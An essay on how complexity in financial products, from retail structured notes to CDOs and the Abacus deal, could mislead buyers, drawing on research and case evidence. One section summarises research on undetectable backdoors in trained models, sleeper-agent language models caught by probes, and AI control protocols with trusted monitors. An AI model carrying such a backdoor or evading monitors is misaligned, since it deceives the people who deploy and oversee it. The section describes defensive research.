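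Sellers of nearly identical financial products often charge households very different prices, and prices can rise when more sellers enter the market. *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) explains this with a model in which firms complicate their prices so that fewer customers can work out which firm is cheapest. Informed customers buy from the cheapest firm, and the rest choose more or less at random.

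With ten firms, each firm gets a tenth of the uninformed customers whatever it charges. It gets all of the informed customers if it is the cheapest and none otherwise. A firm with less than a one-in-ten chance of being the cheapest therefore gains when an informed customer becomes confused. In a simple version of the model, where firms vary their prices unpredictably and each firm's complexity confuses the same number of people, a firm adds complexity 50% of the time if it has one competitor and 77% if it has nine. More competition makes it harder to be the cheapest, so a firm more often profits from confusing people.

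In Carlin's model, the products are alike and some buyers cannot compare prices. The market for AAA tranches was almost the reverse, because anyone could compare the tranches' margins over LIBOR but hardly anyone could compare their risks. Confusion could still help the seller, because an investor who thinks all AAA tranches are equally safe will choose the one with the highest margin, which may well be the riskiest.

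Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) deals with hidden costs, such as the price of printer ink. A firm profits from hiding the price of its ink only if some buyers do not think about ink at all, because sensible buyers assume that a hidden price is high.

An honest competitor can't always win these buyers over by explaining the trick. Suppose a printer costs $100 to make. A firm sells it for $80 and breaks even because half of its customers don't think ahead, and it earns $40 on ink from each of them. An honest rival has to charge $100. If the rival tells everyone about the ink, customers learn to buy the $80 printer and get their ink elsewhere, so the rival still sells nothing.

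Professional investors should be better than printer buyers at guessing what a seller has left out. They could have asked the arranging banks for Clayton's loan reviews and treated a refusal as bad news. But an institution can be as inattentive as a household if its staff gain nothing by asking. According to an SEC complaint, an employee of the hedge fund Paulson & Co. said in January 2007 that ordinary investors had "neither the analytical tools nor the institutional framework" to act before the losses arrived. Paulson was betting heavily against subprime securities, so it stood to lose money if this judgement was wrong.

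### What banks sold to European households

The best evidence that sellers profit from complexity comes from retail structured products, which are investments sold to households with returns set by a formula, usually linked to share prices. Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, studied 53,541 of these products sold in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010. A data company had described every formula in plain English, using a consistent method. Célérier and Vallée wrote software to count the features, possible scenarios (from words such as "if" and "otherwise") and characters in each description.

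Fixeo, which the French bank Crédit Agricole sold in 2010, had three features, four scenarios and a description of 636 characters. If a European share index had not fallen after 18 months, the product ended and paid 112% of the original investment. Otherwise it ran for three years, then paid 124% if the index was at or above its starting level and 100% if the index had fallen by no more than 40%. After a bigger fall, the investor bore the whole loss. The annual return in the best case, which Célérier and Vallée call the headline rate, was 8%.

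Headline rates averaged 8.2%, compared with 3.7% for a benchmark interest rate over the same period. After allowing for other differences between products, each extra feature went with a headline rate 0.29 percentage points higher. Extra features also went with more profit for the bank. For 141 products linked to one share index, Célérier and Vallée compared the price with the bank's cost of covering its obligations. The hidden markup averaged 0.76% a year and was 0.34 percentage points higher for each extra feature.

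Investors did much worse than the headline rates suggested. The products with known results earned an average of 2% a year, 1.7 points less than a risk-free investment. Each extra feature was associated with an annual return 0.40 points lower according to the table of results, but 0.58 points lower according to the text.

Banks seem to have made products more complex so they could advertise high returns, rather than to suit people with unusual needs. Savings banks, whose customers tended to have low or middle incomes, sold more complex products than commercial banks did. Complexity also rose when interest rates fell. It is hard to see why low rates would make households want more complicated risks, but a bank trying to advertise 8% when ordinary savings paid very little would need to add more conditions.

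Célérier and Vallée changed how they described the banks' motives. They wrote in the working paper that their findings were consistent with banks "strategically using product complexity". In the published version, *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017), they called complexity "a by-product" of catering to investors who want high yields. The later wording seems safer, since a bank that adds conditions to raise the headline rate may confuse investors without intending to.

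The study is also limited because results were available for fewer than half of the relevant products that had matured, and the period included a stock market crash. Vokata (2022) points out that expensive, complex products are not necessarily exploitative, because researchers cannot observe everything that investors value. Households also differ from banks, but a AAA rating with an unusually high margin probably appealed to a CDO buyer in much the same way as a headline rate appealed to a saver.

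### Abacus 2007-AC1

Abacus 2007-AC1 was a synthetic CDO that Goldman Sachs created for Paulson. By early 2007, Paulson had identified more than 100 BBB-rated subprime securities that it expected to fail. It favoured pools with adjustable-rate loans, borrowers with low FICO scores, and houses in states such as Florida and Nevada, where prices had risen quickly. Paulson wanted to buy credit default swaps on these securities, and Goldman could supply them by finding investors for a CDO that sold the swaps.

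According to the SEC's complaint, Goldman knew that investors would be reluctant to buy if they learned that somebody betting against the CDO had helped choose its contents, so it approached ACA Management, which had already put together 22 CDOs, to be the "portfolio selection agent". On 9 January 2007, Goldman sent ACA a list of 123 securities from Paulson. ACA kept 55 and suggested 31 others. Paulson later removed eight of ACA's recommendations, and someone at ACA asked why Paulson had rejected all the deals from Wells Fargo, which had a reputation as one of the better subprime lenders. Paulson and ACA agreed on 90 securities in late February.

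ACA believed that Paulson would invest about $200 million in the equity tranche, which would have given Paulson a strong reason to want good securities. The SEC alleged that Goldman had misled ACA about this.

Goldman gave investors a 9-page term sheet, a 65-page presentation and a 178-page offering memorandum. All three stated that ACA had selected the portfolio, and none mentioned Paulson. The presentation had 28 pages on ACA's business and stated that the firm choosing the securities had an "alignment of economic interest" with investors.

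The deal closed on 26 April 2007, and Paulson paid Goldman about $15 million. The German bank IKB bought $150 million of AAA-rated notes. It had told Goldman it was no longer comfortable with CDOs that lacked an independent manager. The notes paid about $1.5 million a year more than LIBOR. ACA's parent company guaranteed the $909 million super-senior tranche, and the Dutch bank ABN AMRO promised to pay if ACA's parent could not. ABN AMRO's fee was about 0.17% a year, also roughly $1.5 million.

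By the end of January 2008, the agencies had downgraded 99% of the portfolio. Paulson made about $1 billion, while IKB lost almost everything it had invested. ACA's parent could not meet its obligations, and Royal Bank of Scotland, part of the group that had taken over ABN AMRO, paid $841 million to get out of the deal, more than 500 times ABN AMRO's annual income from it.

In July 2010, Goldman agreed to pay $550 million to settle the case, with $250 million going to investors and $300 million to the US Treasury, according to the SEC's *Goldman, Sachs & Co. and Fabrice Tourre* (2010). Goldman neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but it acknowledged that it had made a mistake by not disclosing Paulson's role and opposing interests when it said that ACA had selected the portfolio. Fabrice Tourre, the Goldman employee mainly responsible for the deal, "categorically" denied the SEC's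 claim to a Senate panel, HousingWire reported. A jury found him liable in 2013.

Abacus was a complex security, but Goldman did not need complexity to hide Paulson's role. IKB received the list of securities and could have analysed them, as Paulson had. It must also have known that someone would be buying the swaps. But no analysis of the mortgages could have shown that the buyer had helped to choose the securities.

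Paulson's influence may not have made the losses much worse. Most BBB subprime tranches of the time defaulted, so a portfolio chosen by ACA alone might well have failed too. But IKB would probably not have bought the notes if Goldman had told it about Paulson's role.

### False facts in the loan data

Even a buyer who read the record of every mortgage could be misled, because some of the records were false. In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) found false information about the borrower's home equity in 7–14% of loans. These loans defaulted at a rate 70% higher than similar loans did, and every reputable firm in the market sold securities that contained them.

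Piskorski and colleagues compared what sellers told investors about mortgages with a credit bureau's records. SLCG Economic Consulting, summarising an earlier draft, puts the sample at 1.9 million loans from 2005 to 2007. The draft covered two kinds of false statement, that the borrower lived in the house and that there was no second mortgage. About one loan in ten had at least one of them, according to DS News. Sellers reported no second mortgage on more than 15% of the loans that had one.

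A hidden second mortgage makes a loan look much safer than it is. Suppose a house is worth $200,000 and the disclosed mortgage is $160,000. The borrower seems to have $40,000 at stake. If there is also a hidden $40,000 mortgage, the borrower has nothing at stake, and any fall in the house's price leaves the borrower owing more than the house is worth.

Griffin and Maturana, in *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?* (2016), looked for the same two problems and for inflated appraisals in privately securitized loans from 2002 to 2007. They found at least one of the three in nearly half of the loans. Their figure is much higher mainly because they included appraisals, which they compared with automated estimates of the house's value. Those estimates can be wrong, so an apparent overvaluation is weaker evidence of a false statement than an unreported mortgage is.

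Piskorski and colleagues think the false information probably entered the data late in the chain between lender and investor. Borrowers with misreported loans tended to pay higher interest rates than borrowers whose loans matched the description, according to the draft quoted in Kling's *The New Fraud Paper*. Lenders therefore seem to have known about some of the extra risk. If so, a lender's own papers may sometimes have been accurate when the investors' data was not.

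An investor would have needed outside records to find the problem, but could have estimated how common it was from a random sample of loans.

The effect of the misreporting on investors is disputed. Real Estate Research's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's reply to the draft, argues that any deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions. In the draft, Piskorski and colleagues found no evidence that the prices of new securities reflected the misreporting. This could mean that investors were deceived, or that they would not have cared. If a tenth of the loans in a pool default 70% more often than the rest, total defaults rise by only 7%. Misreporting on that scale shows the limits of checking loan records, but it cannot account for most of the losses.

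### Innocent reasons for complexity

Tranches let a cautious fund and a hedge fund invest in the same mortgages while taking very different risks. This is a good reason to divide a pool once, but a weaker reason to divide it two or three times, especially when the new securities are again mostly AAA.

Capital rules also rewarded banks for holding AAA securities, so a bank might want a complex one even if it understood every layer. The buyer and seller would both gain, and whoever had to rescue the bank would bear the cost.

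Hardie and MacKenzie argue that complexity was unavoidable if banks wanted to keep producing additional highly rated securities from the same mortgages, because each round meant repackaging what was left. Their argument explains the sequence of CDOs and CDO-squareds well, without assuming any intent to confuse.

These motives should leave different evidence. If banks used complexity to save capital, regulated banks should have bought most of the complex AAA tranches, and demand should have fallen once the capital charge no longer depended on the rating. If they used it to fit risks to buyers, a clear explanation of the product should not have hurt sales. If they used it to confuse buyers, complex deals should have earned higher profits than simple ones with the same rating, and the least expert investors should have bought the most. Célérier and Vallée found a similar pattern among households.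 Testing this for CDOs would require the arrangers' profits on individual deals.

The banks' own holdings are evidence that they did not deliberately confuse investors. UBS would hardly have kept the super-senior tranches of its own deals if it had designed those deals to get rid of bad mortgages. This argument is weaker for the people who built the deals, since Citigroup paid its CDO traders for creating deals regardless of later losses. A trader paid this way could benefit from confusing his own bank's risk managers as well as outside investors.

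Most of the layering was therefore probably a by-product of the demand for AAA ratings, though it also helped sellers hide problems. Higher default rates on complex deals would not settle whether sellers added layers for that purpose, because banks might have needed more elaborate structures to get a AAA rating for worse loans. A pattern in where the bad loans ended up would be stronger evidence, but a clever seller could have placed them so that nobody would find the pattern.

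## Tampering that no feasible test can detect

A seller who knows which loans are bad may be able to spread them among its CDOs in a way that no buyer could detect. Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge prove this in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as computer scientists think. In their model, the buyer knows the correct default rates and sees exactly what every CDO holds, but doesn't know which loans are bad and lacks the computing power to find out whether the seller has taken advantage of that.

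### Ten bad assets in a pool of a hundred

If a pool holds 100 assets that each have an independent 50% chance of defaulting, the average number of defaults is 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A claim on the pool that fails when more than 60 assets default will therefore fail about 2% of the time. If the seller replaces ten of the assets with ones that are certain to default, the average rises only to 55, but the claim fails about 12% of the time. If the seller replaces 20, it fails 46% of the time.

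Ten assets can do so much damage because random variation in defaults largely cancels out, while guaranteed defaults all shift the total in the same direction. In a pool of *D* assets, about √*D* guaranteed defaults are enough to change the odds substantially. Arora and colleagues compare this to an election in which 10,000 people vote, all but 100 of them at random. The candidate those 100 support wins about 84% of the time.

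Suppose a bank has 1,000 classes of loans, such as loans to borrowers with similar credit scores in one state, and 100 loans in each class. It sells 1,000 CDOs, each made from 100 loans of different classes. Ten classes are bad, so there are 1,000 bad loans. If no loans were bad, about 18 of the 1,000 claims would fail. If the bank puts one bad loan in every CDO, about 22 fail. If it puts ten in each of 100 CDOs and none in the rest, about 28 fail. Concentrating the same bad loans more than doubles the number of extra failures.

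### The lemon cost

Suppose a working used car is worth $1,000, but a fifth of used cars are worthless and buyers can't tell which, so they will offer only $800. The owner of a working car will sell only if it is worth at least $200 less to her than to a buyer, perhaps because she is moving away and needs the cash. This $200 is the lemon cost, the value lost because buyers can't tell which assets the seller knows to be bad.

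The economist Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that a CDO can nearly eliminate the lemon cost. The bank puts all its loans in one pool, sells the senior tranche and keeps the junior one, which takes the first losses. Keeping the junior tranche would be expensive if the loans were bad, so buyers can treat the bank's willingness to keep it as evidence that the loans are good.

The bank in DeMarzo's model has only one pool, so it can't choose where to put the bad loans. Arora and colleagues consider a bank with many pools. They define its lemon cost as the CDOs' average payout with no bad classes, minus their average payout with as many bad classes as the buyer thinks possible, placed where they do the most harm.

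### Looking for a dense subgraph

A buyer can draw all the CDOs as a graph, with a dot for each asset class, a dot for each CDO, and a line wherever a CDO holds a loan from a class. If the bank assigned the loans at random, the lines are random. If it concentrated the bad loans, the graph contains a dense subgraph, meaning a group of classes and a group of CDOs with more lines between them than chance would produce. The planted dense subgraph problem is to tell a random graph from one in which someone has hidden a dense subgraph.

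The ten bad classes in the example would be easy to catch, because they always appear together in the same 100 CDOs. A bank with 100 bad classes could hide them better by giving 50 of its CDOs ten extra bad loans each, choosing the bad classes at random for each CDO. Two ordinary CDOs share about ten classes by chance, with a standard deviation of about three. Two of the rigged CDOs share about eleven, so comparing CDOs in pairs would not expose them.

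The buyer could instead check every possible set of 100 classes to see whether some CDOs hold too many of them, but 1,000 classes contain more than 10¹³⁹ such sets, far too many for any computer to check. Arora and colleagues therefore compare a buyer who has unlimited computing power with one who can use only methods that run in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They reviewed the fast tests known at the time, including comparing pairs of CDOs and counting small loops in the graph, and chose a hidden pattern that none of them would detect.

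### What tampering costs the buyer

The lemon cost depends on the number of asset classes (*N*), the number of CDOs (*M*) and the number of assets in each CDO (*D*). The total number of assets is *MD*, so the ratio *d* = *N*/(*MD*) is 1 divided by the number of assets in each class. In the example, *N* and *M* are 1,000 and *D* is 100, so *d* is 0.01.

The buyer expects *n* bad classes, though there could be up to twice as many. The table gives the lemon cost for the example, in units of what one class would pay if none of its loans defaulted. The formulas behind it leave out constants, so the results are rough.

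| What the bank sells | Buyer with unlimited computation | Real buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, without CDOs | *n* | *n* |
| Tranched CDOs | *dn*, or 0.01*n* | √*d* × *n*, or 0.1*n* |
| CDOs that pay everything or nothing | 0.1*n* | *n* |

A real buyer loses more than a buyer with unlimited computation because the bank can rig more CDOs without the real buyer noticing. A buyer with unlimited computation would spot any pattern too large to occur by chance, so the bank can rig only about *n*/√*D* CDOs (0.1*n* in the example). Against a real buyer, it can rig about *n*√(*M*/*N*) (*n* in the example). Each rigged tranched CDO loses the value of about √*D* loans, which in the example is ten loans, or a tenth of a class. The total cost is therefore the value of 0.01*n* classes for the buyer with unlimited computation and 0.1*n* classes for the real buyer.

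Tranched CDOs still help the real buyer, since 0.1*n* is much less than *n*. In their plain-language article, Arora and colleagues warn that CDOs can make the lemon cost higher than it is without them, but that warning applies to CDOs that pay everything or nothing, when the bank has many more asset classes than CDOs. All-or-nothing CDO-squareds are worse, because tampering can make them almost certain to pay nothing.

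Honest banks suffer too, because a buyer who can't rule out tampering has to assume it. In an example from the longer paper, a bank values loans at 90% of their worth in cash, and 10% of its asset classes are bad. The table shows the bank's loss as a share of what its loans would be worth if no class were bad.

| What the bank does | Loss |
|---|---|
| Sells one well-designed CDO | 1% |
| Sells many CDOs to buyers who can rule out tampering | 2.3% |
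| Sells the loans without CDOs | 6.2% |
| Sells many CDOs to buyers who cannot rule out tampering | 8.5% |
| Sells nothing | 9% |

The results for many CDOs use all-or-nothing claims and payment ranges that Arora and colleagues assumed. These results illustrate how distrust could nearly shut down the market, but they are not estimates for real banks.

### Whether the problem is really hard

Nobody has proved that finding a planted dense subgraph is hard. A Princeton blog post, CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, calls the problem NP-complete. Most computer scientists think no fast method can solve every case of an NP-complete problem. But NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and the buyer faces a random graph. Barak explains in the comments that the theorem needs the problem to be hard on average, which is a stronger assumption than hardness in the worst case. *Technical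 Perspective*, a commentary published with the plain-language article, warned that this assumption was less standard and might be false.

No one has refuted the assumption, and researchers have found more reasons to believe it. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) cites proofs that, for some sizes, the problem is at least as hard as finding a planted clique, a hidden group of dots all joined to one another. No one knows a fast way to find small planted cliques either.

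Other evidence comes from low-degree tests, which are calculations based on simple features of a graph, such as how often small patterns occur. For many problems, these tests work about as well as the best known fast methods. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) reports that this holds for both detecting and locating planted dense subgraphs. Detecting one can be easier than locating it, so a buyer might sometimes know that a bank had tampered without being able to tell which CDOs were affected. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) still describes this gap in difficulty as conjectured.

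Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, showed that low-degree tests are not always a reliable guide to what fast tests can detect. The paper constructs a family of graphs that no low-degree test can tell from random ones, but a fast algebraic test can, even after someone randomly changes a small share of the lines. These graphs were built for the purpose and are not planted dense subgraphs, so the CDO theorem still holds.

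*Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (Chen and Li, 2026) lists planted dense subgraph among the problems where predictions based on low-degree tests have been correct. It also proves that, for some hidden patterns in very sparse graphs, if low-degree tests fail, then no test at all can succeed once there is some noise. Above a certain density of lines, however, the proof covers only fairly tree-like patterns, which excludes dense subgraphs. The assumption behind the CDO theorem is therefore plausible but less secure than it seemed before Mao's result.

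### How much of 2008 it could explain

The theorem assumes a seller with many CDOs that draw on the same asset classes. In *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, Zuckerman (2010) points out that a single mortgage typically doesn't appear in several CDOs, but that such overlap is common with credit default swaps.

Cordell and colleagues found that each BBB-rated subprime bond appeared in CDOs about 6.7 times on average, which gives a rough idea of the overlap. If each bond is treated as an asset class, *d* is about 0.15, and the lemon cost would be about 0.15*n* with unlimited computation and 0.39*n* for a real buyer. This gap is much smaller than in the example. It would be wider if similar bonds were grouped into larger classes, but narrower for a single bank, since the count covers the whole market.

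Keith Irwin, a reader of the CITP post, objected that the problem might be manageable for CDOs of realistic size, or that an approximate answer might be good enough. Barak conceded that he and his co-authors had not thoroughly studied the CDOs on the market, though he expected real-world complications to make detection harder.

The model also assumes that different asset classes default independently, but more than half of the BBB subprime tranches issued late in the boom defaulted. When that many assets fail, how the seller arranged the worst ones matters much less.

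Hardie and MacKenzie stress that the arranging banks lost heavily on their own CDOs, which also counts against this theory. In the model, the seller keeps the junior tranche and sells the senior one, but UBS and Citigroup kept super-senior tranches, the ones this kind of tampering damages. A bank could have rigged only the CDOs it planned to sell, but there is no sign that any did. Abacus involved a different kind of deception, in which Goldman hid who had helped choose the assets.

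Market data may never show whether a seller tampered. In one version of the model, good classes have default rates between 20% and 80%, and bad ones between 50% and 80%. Half of the good classes look like bad ones even after the defaults, so a buyer who has lost money may be unable to prove tampering. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their theory hard to test, especially without a public record of trades. The theory is therefore better evidence of what a dishonest bank could have done than of what caused the losses in 2008.

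### CDOs that are safe from tampering

A seller has no simple way to prove it hasn't tampered, because there is no known short proof that an arbitrary graph lacks a dense subgraph. Arora and colleagues instead suggest changing how a CDO pays. An ordinary CDO pays according to the total number of defaults, which is why √*D* bad assets can do so much harm. Under a different rule, the seller might need many more bad assets to do the same harm, which would make the pattern dense enough for known tests to find. They suggest this only for their simplified model and leave the details to a later paper.

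Zuckerman would require the bank to assign classes to CDOs in a fixed pattern, an expander graph, which spreads any small group of classes over nearly as many CDOs as possible. The bank could still decide which class went in which position, and a buyer could easily check that it had followed the pattern.

Suppose each class appears in 20 CDOs, and the pattern guarantees that any ten classes together appear in at least 190 different CDOs. Ten bad classes take up 200 places, so wherever the bank puts them, at least 180 CDOs contain exactly one of them. By Zuckerman's bound, rearranging the bad classes could change the tranches' total value by at most a tenth of what the bad assets themselves could cost.

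Assigning the loans at random would be simpler, but a bank could secretly try many random arrangements and choose the most profitable. With Zuckerman's pattern, the guarantee holds for every arrangement. It also holds for any tranche, and when a common factor such as house prices affects all the assets. But each class can appear in only a limited number of CDOs. The pattern also doesn't reduce the ordinary cost of bad loans, so it can't protect a buyer if most of a bank's loans are bad.

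### Undetectable flaws in trained models

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved a related result about machine learning in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Suppose a customer pays someone else to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A dishonest trainer can leave a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. If the customer can only submit inputs and see the answers, no feasible test can reveal the backdoor. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that much of internet security also depends on.

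For some simple types of model, they proved that even a customer who can inspect the whole model and its training data cannot feasibly tell whether it has a backdoor. This stronger result depends on less familiar assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are.

In both theorems, the seller knows a secret that the buyer can't recover even with full access to the product. Both cover only deliberate tampering, not honest mistakes, and neither shows how often tampering happens. But a rigged set of CDOs loses the buyer money on average without the seller doing anything more, while a backdoor in a model does no harm until somebody uses it. The CDO seller also needs many products and a stock of bad assets, whereas the trainer needs only one model, which can be as accurate on ordinary inputs as an honestly trained one.

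Backdoors made in practice may be easier to find. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied language models trained to misbehave when given a particular trigger. A simple test of the models' internal activity predicted almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since nobody had designed those backdoors to be undetectable.

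A customer can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) describes ways to do this that build on an older idea. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answers follow a simple rule. Suppose, for example, that the correct answer for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their correct answers. To get the answer for an input *x*, the customer picks a random input *r*, asks the model about *r* and *x* − *r*, and adds the results. Each question is random on its own, so a flaw planted at *x* has hardly any effect.

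If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, this sum is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the customer repeats the process 15 times with different random inputs and takes the majority answer, the chance of error is less than one in a billion. But the method works only if the correct answers have a known mathematical structure, and nobody has found a comparable structure for legal advice or large software projects.

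Another defence is to watch for the input that activates the backdoor, which Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu study in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024). In their model, the attacker must make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives. They prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can efficiently learn from examples. But under a strong cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size.

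For tasks without such structure, a customer can still limit what a suspect model can do. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt and colleagues tested ways of using a capable but untrusted model to write code. In one of them, a weaker, trusted model scored each piece of code for suspiciousness, and trusted humans checked the most suspicious pieces. The customer doesn't need to know whether the untrusted model has a hidden flaw, but the protection depends on the weaker model and the human reviewers recognising harmful code.

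## Whether complex securities lost more and whether their prices showed it

Market data might not reveal whether a bank tampered with its CDOs, but they do show how much investors lost on each kind of security and how much interest it paid when new. If complexity misled investors, complex securities should have lost more than simpler ones with the same rating, without paying enough extra interest to compensate. MBS and CDOs need to be considered separately because their AAA tranches had nearly opposite outcomes.

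### Small losses on AAA mortgage securities

Subprime mortgage-backed securities (MBS) with AAA ratings lost surprisingly little. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig studied MBS issued without government backing. By December 2013, the AAA subprime securities had lost an average of 0.42%, according to a passage quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018). AAA securities backed by prime loans, which went to borrowers with good credit, had lost 2.2%.

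The size of the cushions probably explains this odd ranking. The agencies trusted the better loans too much and accepted smaller cushions for them. Cordell and colleagues found that the average AAA tranche had a cushion of 23% in mostly subprime deals, but only 6% in deals backed by prime loans or by Alt-A loans, which ranked between prime and subprime.

Losses on all such MBS, including the lower tranches, totaled less than $350 billion by the end of 2013, or about 6.5% of their value before the crisis, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*.

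Ospina and Uhlig accept that even 0.42% is a large loss for AAA securities. If AAA corporate bonds default at Fitch's ten-year rate and investors recover half their money in a default, the expected loss is about 0.1%. The subprime securities lost about four times as much. The 0.42% figure leaves out the losses of investors who had to sell at panic prices, which could be far larger.

### Large losses on AAA CDOs

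CDOs did much worse. Cordell and colleagues estimated that investors would lose $420 billion of the $641 billion they had put into the 727 CDOs. The table gives the average and median write-down for each type of tranche. The write-down is the share of principal that investors had already lost by March 2011 or were expected to lose later.

| Original rating | Amount issued | Average write-down | Median write-down |
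|---|---|---|---|
| Senior AAA | $398 billion | 55% | 59% |
| Junior AAA | $138 billion | 80% | 100% |
| AA | $36 billion | 91% | 100% |
| A | $19 billion | 93% | 100% |
| BBB | $18 billion | 91% | 100% |

At these average rates, the AAA tranches alone lost about $330 billion. Senior AAA tranches issued in 1999 and 2000 lost an average of 4%, while those issued in 2007 lost 76%.

About 29% of the total is a forecast based on the depressed prices of 2011, so investors may have lost somewhat less. But even if every remaining asset had paid in full, they would have lost nearly $300 billion.

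Financial institutions reported an even larger $542 billion in CDO write-downs, according to a thesis abstract by Anna Katherine Barnett-Hart that HousingWire reproduced. Write-downs are different from lost principal because institutions often write down a security when its market price falls, whether or not it later pays.

### Why both results can be true

AAA subprime MBS were protected until losses on their mortgage pool passed 23%. The junior AAA tranches of CDOs built from BBB securities had a slightly larger cushion, averaging 25%, but losses of only 8% in most subprime pools were enough to wipe out the BBB tranches, and the CDO's cushion with them.

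In early 2007, forecasters generally expected subprime pools to lose 3% to 5%. Losses would therefore have had to be about five to eight times the forecast to reach the AAA subprime MBS, but only about two or three times the forecast to destroy the CDOs.

CDOs bought the parts of the MBS market that failed. Cordell and colleagues traced 83% of BBB-rated subprime bonds, by value, into at least one CDO, compared with 8% of AAA-rated ones. The 8% overstates the CDOs' AAA holdings, because a CDO often bought only part of a bond. Those holdings, including swaps, came to about 1% of the AAA subprime bonds issued.

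Banks issued $77 billion of BBB subprime MBS, about 3% of the $2.4 trillion total, so losing the entire BBB layer would hardly have shown up in the figures for subprime MBS as a whole. But $64 billion of these bonds became $140 billion of CDO assets, because several CDOs could sell swaps on the same bond.

This double counting also explains how CDOs could lose $420 billion when the market for private MBS lost less than $350 billion. The CDO total also counts some losses twice because CDOs bought tranches of one another. The losses on swaps were gains for the protection buyers, so adding the CDO and MBS totals would greatly exaggerate the cost of the mortgage defaults.

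### Comparing one mortgage deal with another

The gap between CDOs and MBS shows the effect an extra layer could have, but MBS also varied in complexity. In *Complexity in Structured Finance*, Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016) examined 2,050 subprime and Alt-A deals from 1999 to 2007, containing 22,395 securities. They left out CDOs because data on them were scarce.

Ghent and colleagues built an index of each deal's complexity from five measures, with roughly similar weights: the number of tranches, the number of loan groups, the length of the prospectus, the number of pages describing the mortgages, and the number of pages describing the waterfall. A loan group is a part of the mortgage pool that pays its own senior tranches, while the junior tranches usually depend on the whole pool. The average deal had 16 tranches and a 147-page prospectus. The most complex had 68 tranches, 10 loan groups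 and a 391-page prospectus.

By August 2013, 37% of the AAA securities had defaulted by the paper's definition. AAA securities in deals one standard deviation more complex than average were 6.2 percentage points more likely to default, a relative increase of about 17% (18% in the published version, *Complexity in Structured Finance*, 2019). For securities with lower ratings, the difference was only 0.7 points and could easily have been due to chance. Most of those securities defaulted regardless of the deal's complexity.

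A default rate of 37% can be consistent with Ospina and Uhlig's loss of 0.42%, because Ghent and colleagues counted a security as defaulting if it lost any principal or if an agency cut its rating to roughly CCC. Many of these securities must have lost little or nothing. If the two samples were alike, the average loss on a AAA security that defaulted by this definition would have been only about 1.1%.

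### Was it complexity or bad loans?

The average deal grew from 11 tranches in 1999 to 19 in 2006. Deals became more complex during the same years in which lending standards fell, so in a simple comparison, the effects of bad loans would look like effects of complexity. Ghent and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing deals from the same year. When they compared deals from the same quarter, using only those issued since 2004, the effect of complexity across all ratings shrank from 2.7 points to 1.9.

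Loan quality is harder to rule out as an explanation. Complex deals contained slightly worse mortgages. The average foreclosure rate was 15%, and it was about half a percentage point higher for each standard deviation of complexity. Allowing for foreclosures lowered the effect of complexity on AAA securities only from 6.2 points to 6.1. About half of the AAA securities had detailed data on borrowers' credit scores, deposits and paperwork, and among these the effect was 5.2 points after allowing for those factors too.

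Ghent and colleagues suggest that complex waterfalls let cash leak to the junior tranches. Many deals released spare cash to these tranches as long as the mortgages passed certain tests. In one reported case, Carrington Capital Management managed the loans in a deal and also owned the equity tranche. It allegedly released millions of dollars to its own tranche by modifying overdue loans so that they counted as up to date. The equity tranche might still fail later, but the senior investors had already lost some of their protection.

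This explanation is plausible, but the statistics do not test it directly. A foreclosure rate from a single month is a crude summary of a pool's history, since it does not show how much the lender lost on each house. The study also counts securities rather than dollars. Splitting the AAA part of a deal into more tranches can create some that are repaid much later, and an agency is more likely to downgrade a security that has not been paid off when a crisis arrives. Part of the effect may come from this delay rather than from anything investors failed to understand.

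Ghent and colleagues also tested whether complexity served the buyers. If banks created loan groups to suit investors with different tastes, the groups within a deal should differ a lot. The average credit score of a loan group typically differed by only about 7 points from others in the same deal, and by about 21 points from groups in other deals. The main exception was loan size, probably because Fannie Mae and its sister company Freddie Mac could buy only securities backed by smaller loans. Most of the division into groups therefore had some other purpose, though this does not show that banks meant to confuse anyone.

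### Complex mortgage deals paid no more

Investors did not charge more for holding the complex securities. AAA securities paid an average of 0.26 percentage points above LIBOR, and those from deals one standard deviation more complex paid almost exactly the same. Ghent and colleagues' tables show no reliable difference in either direction, although they write in their introduction that complex deals paid less.

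The missing compensation was probably tiny. If each default lost investors 1.1% of their principal, a 6.2-point increase in the chance of default would cost them about 0.07% of principal. Over five years, an extra 0.014 percentage points of interest a year would have covered it. This rough estimate would be too low if defaults in complex deals were unusually costly, and Ghent and colleagues found lower returns on these deals. But it suggests that 17% more defaults meant far less than 17% more money lost.

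The rating agencies may have missed the risk too. Valkanov and Ghent (2014) wrote in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper that agencies were more lenient with complex deals. By 2016, Ghent and colleagues reported only that they had found no sign that the agencies understood these deals were riskier.

### Commercial mortgages

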